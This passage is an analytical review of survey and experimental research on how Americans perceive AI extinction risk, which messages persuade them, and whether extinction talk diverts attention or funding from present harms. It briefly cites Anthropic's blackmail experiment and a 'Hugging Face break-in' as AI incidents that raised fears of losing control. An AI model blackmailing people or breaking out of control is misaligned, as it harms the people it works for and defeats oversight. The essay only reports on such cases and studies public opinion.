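These comparisons can't show whether people became more afraid of extinction, because a person could start to fear it in September and still expect AI to be useful at work. Pollsters don't seem to have asked an identically worded question about human survival both before and after that month. Quinnipiac reported no such question in March, and in 2023 it asked whether AI would threaten or help humanity. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same core questions in two surveys this year, but the second ended in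 July, so a third round would be very useful.

Polls that only look alike are hard to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents said so in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Some of them might have said "too quickly" without that option.

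A survey's publication date can also mislead readers about when people were asked. Pew published its figures on concern and excitement on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned, but had collected them in June.

### Who worries more

Majorities or near-majorities of both American parties are worried about AI, but the size of the gap between them varies with the question.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
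| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| Very concerned about AI (March 2026) | 49% | 28% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | Landymore |
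| Development should pause (Politico, September 2026) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | Landymore |

Democrats and Republicans differ most in how strongly they feel about AI and how fast they think it should develop. In March, the parties differed by 21 points in the share who were very concerned about AI, but by only 11 points in the share who were very or somewhat concerned. Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, which may make his supporters reluctant to call for a slowdown even when they see a danger. Neither party has gained much from the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither to do a good job.

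Women are more worried than men about AI. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar difference across the five countries Seismic surveyed, where people on lower incomes were also more worried than average.

Familiarity with AI seems to go with more worry by one measure and less by another. Half of the Americans who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But Chapman found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Both findings could be right, because knowing about AI is different from using it, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

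Americans are also more worried than people in many other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Because the question was about daily life, South Koreans could be more relaxed about chatbots and still take the risk of extinction as seriously as Americans do.

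## Which messages change minds or move people to act?

Polls measure what people already think, so finding out what changes their minds requires showing them messages and comparing their reactions. Four studies did this between October 2025 and August 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Extinction messages ranked last in a comparison of 18 messages, but five months later an hour-long event about extinction increased the fears of an audience at Harvard. Both results can be right, because a message can persuade people even if they find other messages more compelling.

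### A contest between 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks, and MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose.

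The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If a message about jobs appeared 200 times, and people picked it as most compelling 90 times and least compelling 30 times, its score would be (90 − 30) / 200 = +0.30. If a message about extinction also appeared 200 times, with 30 picks as most compelling and 80 as least compelling, its score would be (30 − 80) / 200 = −0.25.

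In the real test, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last, below inequality and mental health. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the study's summary describes it as the worst theme in every group.

The extinction messages came last, but this shows only that they did worse than the other messages, not that they failed. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must get negative scores however good they all are. A respondent who finds all four messages gripping and another who finds all four dull give identical answers if they put the messages in the same order. Trippenbach and colleagues also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so they can't tell whether the extinction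 messages made people more willing to act, less willing or had no effect. Their conclusion that such risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" goes further than their data.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower the average. This happened with mental health, where respondents disliked a message from someone who said AI "was a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style of the message, but a different set of extinction messages could have done better.

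A theme's name can also hide what its messages contain. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports how much American voters agreed with public figures' statements about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was a warning that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and installs a rich and powerful elite. This fits the strong result for jobs, but a complaint about a rich elite is also about inequality, which did badly in the MaxDiff test.

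An average over the whole public may be the wrong measure for a campaign, since a few very committed people can start a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others to act. They consider this group unusual, and they are probably right, but activists are usually unusual. By contrast, people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

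The team had mixed incentives. Its members came from the Seismic Foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. But before it ran the test, Seismic was looking for ways to engage people through everyday concerns.

### Warnings from company leaders or a real incident

A dial test shows in more detail how people react to a speech or script. Each member of a focus group turns a dial up when they like what they are hearing and down when they don't. Software averages the dial readings and plots them as a moving line, so researchers can find the sentence where approval starts to fall. The group then discusses what it heard.

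The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of these tests with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script, tested in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

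For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering. The account reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but this time the resemblance seemed to help.

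The script that worked began with current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. The break-in came next, followed by future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humans on its own. Government measures came last. This order was meant to earn the audience's trust with familiar complaints before asking it to believe something stranger. However, Engagious had settled on roughly this order before the research began and describes no group that heard the topics in a different one, so the tests show that this order can work but not that it works better than others.

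Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not believe about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. Engagious does not name a sponsor. It also gives no sample size or dial scores, so readers cannot judge how large the "sizable" effect was. The last group met six days before the fuller accounts of the break-in appeared, so participants heard an early version of the story.

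Another surprising result from the first round was that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. Campaigners who want only these policies may not need to persuade people that AI could kill everyone.

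Conservatives were more receptive to the specific policies than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men feared that China would not limit itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that promised longer lives and described AI as an "infinitely patient tutor". Participants did not believe many of its claims. This is weak evidence about how the safety message would do against real opposition, because an AI company would write its own script and could learn from these failures.

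### Human-like words and a text about catastrophe

The critics who object to words such as "thinks" and "understands" assume that these words change what readers believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this in an experiment with 815 Americans who had no training in computer science. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models, which power chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what a shop or video site shows its users.

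Hou and colleagues edited the articles to make two versions. In one, readers learned that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, they learned that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a comprehension test.

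When the researchers combined the two technologies, they found evidence against a meaningful effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, faith in safety testing and whether AI is good for society. The result for the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

They also asked about blame, which the 2024 experiment by Inie, Bender and their colleagues had left out. Participants read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, then ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. Human-like wording in the articles made no noticeable difference to the rankings. This counts against the critics, but the list of answers reminded participants that a company was involved, which is what the critics fear human-like wording will make people forget. An open question about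 who was to blame would be a better test.

Another 97 participants read excerpts about catastrophe, including an article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. These readers did change their minds. On five-point scales, their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both rose slightly among readers of the neutral articles.

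Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the first change and about 37 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis is that the average answer changed, and the other is that it did not. A factor of 37 means that the observed answers are 37 times more probable if the average changed than if it did not. The factors measure the strength of the evidence for each change, so they do not mean that the first change was thousands of times larger.

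The factor depends on the size of the average change, how consistent the changes are, and how many people took part. Suppose people on each of two diets lose an average of two kilograms. On the first diet nearly everyone loses about two, while on the second some people lose ten and others gain six. The first diet provides much stronger evidence of an effect. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but asked different questions about safety testing each time, which probably made the changes in the answers about testing less consistent.

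It is unclear whether reading about catastrophe changed how much people agreed that humans could lose control of AI. Their agreement fell by 0.14 points, but the Bayes factor was 0.68, and Hou and colleagues treat anything between one third and three as inconclusive. They also used different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones seem to have drawn less agreement from everyone. Agreement fell more among people who read the neutral articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The catastrophe text may therefore have made its readers more worried than they would otherwise have been, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

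Public research bodies in the United States and South Korea helped fund this work, and the team was not trying to find a slogan. But everyone answered the second set of questions right after reading. Someone who has just read several pages of warnings may guess what the researchers expect, or may feel differently a week later.

### An audience at Harvard

A live event gives a speaker more time and lets the audience object. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

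In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so a few people moving up a range can raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

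Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts are unlikely to have had less room to move up. They may have already known the arguments or been better at spotting weaknesses in them. With groups this small, chance could also account for some of the difference.

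The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. The event shows that Soares could make worried people more worried, but it gives little evidence about people who would never attend such a talk.

Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and people who left early may have been less impressed. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Soares had a stake in the result, since he co-wrote both the book and the study and gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates.

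### Does fear of death make people reject the message?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the public's weak response to extinction messages: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

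The first explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's beliefs. Someone who hears that "everyone dies" might therefore dismiss the warning to feel safe again.

In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something like dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone reads an essay that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that Americans who wrote about death will judge its author more harshly.

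Researchers have struggled to repeat this result. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tried with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories and failed, whether or not the original researchers helped design the study. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, failed in five more studies.

One of those five is especially relevant because 47 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Treger and colleagues found no significant differences between them and the people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. One of many additional analyses suggested that people who wrote about the end of the world judged the essay more harshly than people who wrote about their own death, but a result that weak can easily appear by chance among so many tests.

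The theory still has some support. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies and concluded that some effects are real but many individual findings may be spurious. It recommends that future researchers expect a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only 3% of the variation in people's responses. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* cites defenders of the theory who blame flawed methods for the failure in the 21 laboratories. Another project, the *Registered Replication Report* on an earlier experiment, confirmed in 22 laboratories that reminders can bring thoughts of death to mind. That is only the theory's first step, and doesn't show that people then defend their beliefs.

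The message test results don't fit well with the explanation that thoughts of death make people reject a message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on an enormous scale, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. In focus groups about children, participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. If the explanation were right, both themes should have done poorly too.

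### Growth, personal relevance and plausibility

The evidence that people underestimate exponential growth is much better. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every six months. After five years, the tasks will be about 1,000 times as long, but someone who expects every half-year to add as much as the first will predict only 11 times. Even highly educated people make this kind of mistake. It could explain why the events of *AI 2027* seem unrealistic to many readers.

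But an extinction message doesn't have to mention growth, and the 2023 statement didn't. Predictions of huge job losses usually also assume that AI will improve quickly, yet the jobs message ranked first in the test. A reader can also understand doubling and still doubt that it will continue.

The third explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect, though the finding is mainly about memory. Almost anyone can imagine losing a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected the public so strongly. Many viewers had experienced the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

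Personal relevance doesn't explain every result, however. Messages about children came second even among people without children. The Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe seem more plausible to dial-test participants, though it did not affect them personally.

This fits better with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why Adam Raine's death drew so much attention. They ran their message test nine months before the break-in, when people warning about loss of control of AI had no comparable incident to describe. If they repeated the test now with a message about the break-in, the extinction theme might do better.

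### The reasons people gave in 2023

Researchers can also ask people why they reject a message. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, which studies public attitudes to AI, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the new statement on extinction. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and a single explanation could fall into several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
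| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that many respondents objected to the comparison of AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. The comparison made the risk easier to understand, but it also gave people something to disagree with. Others said climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

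The 21.6% who said "not yet" may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they may also have judged the systems of 2023 correctly. One respondent pointed out that Apple's Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Many assumed that a danger didn't need attention until it existed. A campaigner could answer them by explaining why preparation takes years, without first proving that extinction is likely.

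These answers can't rule out the theory about fear of death. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and an unconscious defence would not appear in their explanations. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have been rationalising. The answers are also more than three years old. One respondent argued that companies could clearly control AI because they had filtered out sexual and illegal content. The Hugging Face break-in has made that argument harder to defend.

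### Opinions, intentions and actions

The studies measured different outcomes, so a message that did well in one of them might do badly in another.

| Study | What it measured | What it compared | Who was behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people found most compelling, as a guide to their willingness to act | 18 messages with one another | Campaigners who want public action on AI |
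| Engagious | Reactions to a script, belief in future dangers and support for policies | Two versions of the script | A research firm that names no sponsor |
| Hou and colleagues | Beliefs about AI | Human-like and plain wording, and answers before and after a text about catastrophe | University researchers with public funding |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk, confidence and whether extinction risk should be a priority | Answers before and after an event | The event's moderator and its speaker |
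| Rethink Priorities | Stated reasons for disagreeing | No messages | A research group interested in how to communicate AI risk |

None of these studies recorded whether anyone later signed a petition, gave money or contacted a politician. Someone can raise their estimate of the chance of extinction to 70% and still do nothing, perhaps because they think nothing would help. People can also support a policy in a focus group and never think about it again.

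Internet searches are a little closer to behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the experts published their statement in May 2023, but remained extremely low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher after news of Adam Raine's death in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people who fear AI may search for other terms, and the data end a year before Jacob Coxon's warning.

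A better experiment would randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, a message about extinction, both messages or an unrelated text. It would then give everyone an easy way to e-mail their representative and count how many did. Including the unrelated text would show whether even the less effective message works better than none. The experiment would have to be large, because few people write to politicians. If 1% did so after the unrelated text and 2% after one of the messages, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require over 9,000 people, almost nine times as many as Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed.

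## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Even a persuasive warning about extinction could do damage if it made people care less about biased software or lost jobs. Crawford and Calo put forward an early form of this distraction hypothesis in 2016, and the editors of *Nature* repeated it in 2023. For years people asserted or denied it without testing it. There is now fairly good evidence on public opinion, but the evidence on how lawmakers spend their time is poor.

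### The argument and its premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the hypothesis from articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
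- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about AI systems that don't exist yet.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about extinction is real, whether that talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have both attracted investors and made more people worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. They conclude that the claim that talk of extinction draws attention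 away from present harms is largely unsupported.

They also doubt the second premise, because one cause can gain without another losing. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a developer that removes biased and toxic text from its training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The reconstruction's first three effects mostly concern what companies gain rather than where attention goes. The reconstruction also leaves out the most obvious mechanism, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described in their 2023 essay: people and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about where to direct it.

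Limited attention doesn't prove the hypothesis either. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about runaway AI might otherwise have spent them reading about football.

The hypothesis is easier to test as four separate claims. Talk of extinction might make the public less concerned about present harms, reduce press coverage of them, take money from people who study them, or use up time lawmakers could spend on them. A foundation could move its money without any change in public opinion, so evidence for or against one claim doesn't settle the others.

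Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also implies a judgement about which danger matters more. If Evan Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, it would make sense to move some attention from bias to extinction. If the chance is negligible, attention to extinction is wasted even when it takes no attention from other causes. Researchers can't settle that disagreement by measuring where attention goes.

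### What readers of extinction headlines think about other harms

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the best test of the claim about public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose the most convenient results afterwards.

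One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

All participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, a measure they call capability. They later realised that this question might confuse a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

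The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, with adjusted P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so about three would be significant by chance even if no effect were real. The adjustment makes the P values larger to allow for this.

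| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
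| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. In Study 1 they also made immediate harm seem more plausible, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from it. In Study 3 this rise was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

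The strongest evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, but its P value before the adjustment was below 0.01, so it deserves to be taken seriously. Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement rather than only one of each kind, found a slight rise instead. The two results average out to a fall of about 0.15 points.

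A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so a result that is not significant doesn't prove that there is no effect. For impact, the figures from Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, and a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is well outside that range. Study 3 also makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on the other two ten-point measures of immediate harm. Reading a few headlines about extinction does not seem to make people much less worried about bias or lost jobs, at least for the next few minutes.

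Months of such headlines might have a different effect. The survey could also hide a distraction effect: if talk of extinction makes people forget about bias, asking them about bias reminds them of it just before they answer. Ratings also don't force people to choose, so someone can give both dangers nine out of ten and then donate, vote or argue about only one. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition in the earlier studies, which come closer to testing priorities, but their main article reports only the ratings.

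Another limitation is that the control group read nothing. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace a story about a biased hiring program, so the reader never learns about the program. The experiment couldn't detect that loss because it only added headlines.

The participants also considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones. A threat that people find remote may not draw much of their attention away from present harms. Existential risks might draw more of it after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations of September 2026.

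Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she said only that debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. Six months before the paper appeared, Gilardi had co-written an article warning that dominant narratives about AI can skew policy agendas and research priorities, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulation.

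The 2026 polls are a cruder test, but they cover a period when people heard much more talk of extinction. In Quinnipiac's polls, neither opposition to local data centres nor the expectation of harm in daily life fell measurably between March and September. If September's warnings distracted people from present harms, the effect was too small to outweigh their other sources of worry.

### What the news covers

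Extinction gets a small share of the news coverage of AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 from 27 countries, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and classify the harms described in each. The model found at least one harm in each of 16,312 articles, and several in many of them.

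| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
| --- | --- |
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The period includes the pause letter and the 2023 statement on extinction, which gave journalists plenty of reasons to write about existential risk.

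The classification was rough. GPT-4o got an F1 score of 0.60 on a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. F1 combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect classifier gets 1. GPT-4o put about 15% of the sample in plainly wrong categories. Errors that large could reverse the order of content safety and existential risk, but not of societal and existential risk, which are 43 points apart. The team could also download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links.

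People who worry about AI's use of water and electricity have the best grounds for complaining that talk of extinction draws attention away from their concerns, since existential risk got almost four times as many articles as environmental risk. But many of the fights over data centres came after those articles.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries by the same three researchers, used different categories and a more accurate classifier. Among American articles about AI's harms, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second category includes ordinary chatbot mistakes as well as loss of control and extinction, so the similar percentages don't show that the two framings received equal coverage. Left-leaning outlets mostly reported the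 ordinary mistakes, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on loss of control and extinction.

The discrimination category also mixes different kinds of complaint. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning complaints included chatbots that favoured leftists and an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. The percentages alone therefore don't show that conservative media care more about the harms AI ethics researchers study.

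A topic's share of coverage can also fall while the number of articles about it rises. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the Wall Street Journal for articles that contained both a word for AI and a word for risk. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Some of them only mentioned the two subjects separately, but a 25-fold increase is large enough that coverage of present harms could have grown even if its share fell. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about AI's present harms and none about extinction. If a few years later it publishes 930 about present harms and 70 about extinction, the share about present harms has fallen from 100% to 93%, but there are more than nine times as many of them.

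Shen also used software to find recurring topics in those articles and match them to types of risk. There were topics that matched privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and economic and environmental harm. None matched discrimination or the safety of AI systems. The method is coarse and the paper is written for investors, but it shows no sign that talk of extinction drew attention away from bias.

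Favorable business coverage, rather than talk of extinction, may be what draws attention away from present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found that AI coverage was largely positive and framed in economic terms. If so, stories about biased software compete mainly with stories about product launches. More recent coverage may be less positive. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found a cautious tone and more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures.

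These studies describe what newspapers print, but they don't test whether talk of extinction changes it. A better test would check whether articles about bias become rarer in weeks when articles about extinction surge. The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation would be ideal for this, but Allaham and colleagues' data end in October 2024 and Shen's in December 2025.

Internet searches offer a rough version of that test for 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues cite them as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from present harms. Americans and others searched more for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" after that spring's warnings about extinction than between the launch of ChatGPT and the warnings. Searches for autonomous weapons fell. But general interest in AI was growing too. One attempt to separate the two influences with a statistical model found that interest in existential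 risk slightly reduced searches for "copyright", slightly increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and had no clear effect on most other topics. Any event that the model left out could have produced these small effects, and most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI.

### Who gets the money

The funding figures seem to fit the distraction hypothesis much better. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people in the field. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed as much as in all of 2025.

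Other donors are increasing their giving too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The totals are roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, although some figures are guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

The largest comparable effort on present harms, Humanity AI, is much smaller. Ten American foundations announced it in October 2025, and it will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the initiative's shared fund gave its first $8 million to 12 organisations in 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open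 call.

The true ratio is uncertain because foundations and governments also fund work on present harms outside Humanity AI, and because the two categories overlap. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, second on Manifund's list for 2026, counts AI's effects on young people as part of its safety-related programme.

Concern about extinction has diverted money from work on present harms only if donors would otherwise have funded that work, and a large funding gap is not evidence that they would have. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. If its staff stopped worrying about AI catastrophe, they would probably spend more on another of those causes, such as preventing pandemics, rather than on audits of hiring software.

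The pool of donations isn't fixed. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, far more than AI safety receives now. Funding for AI safety and for work on present AI harms could both grow a great deal without reducing each other.

Work on extinction risk and work on present harms are most likely to compete directly for money within a single foundation. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and also supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI's risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The second grant came from the foundation's programme for just societies, democracy and rights, which might well have spent the money on present harms. But the two grants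 total $450,000, less than a thousandth of Humanity AI's budget.

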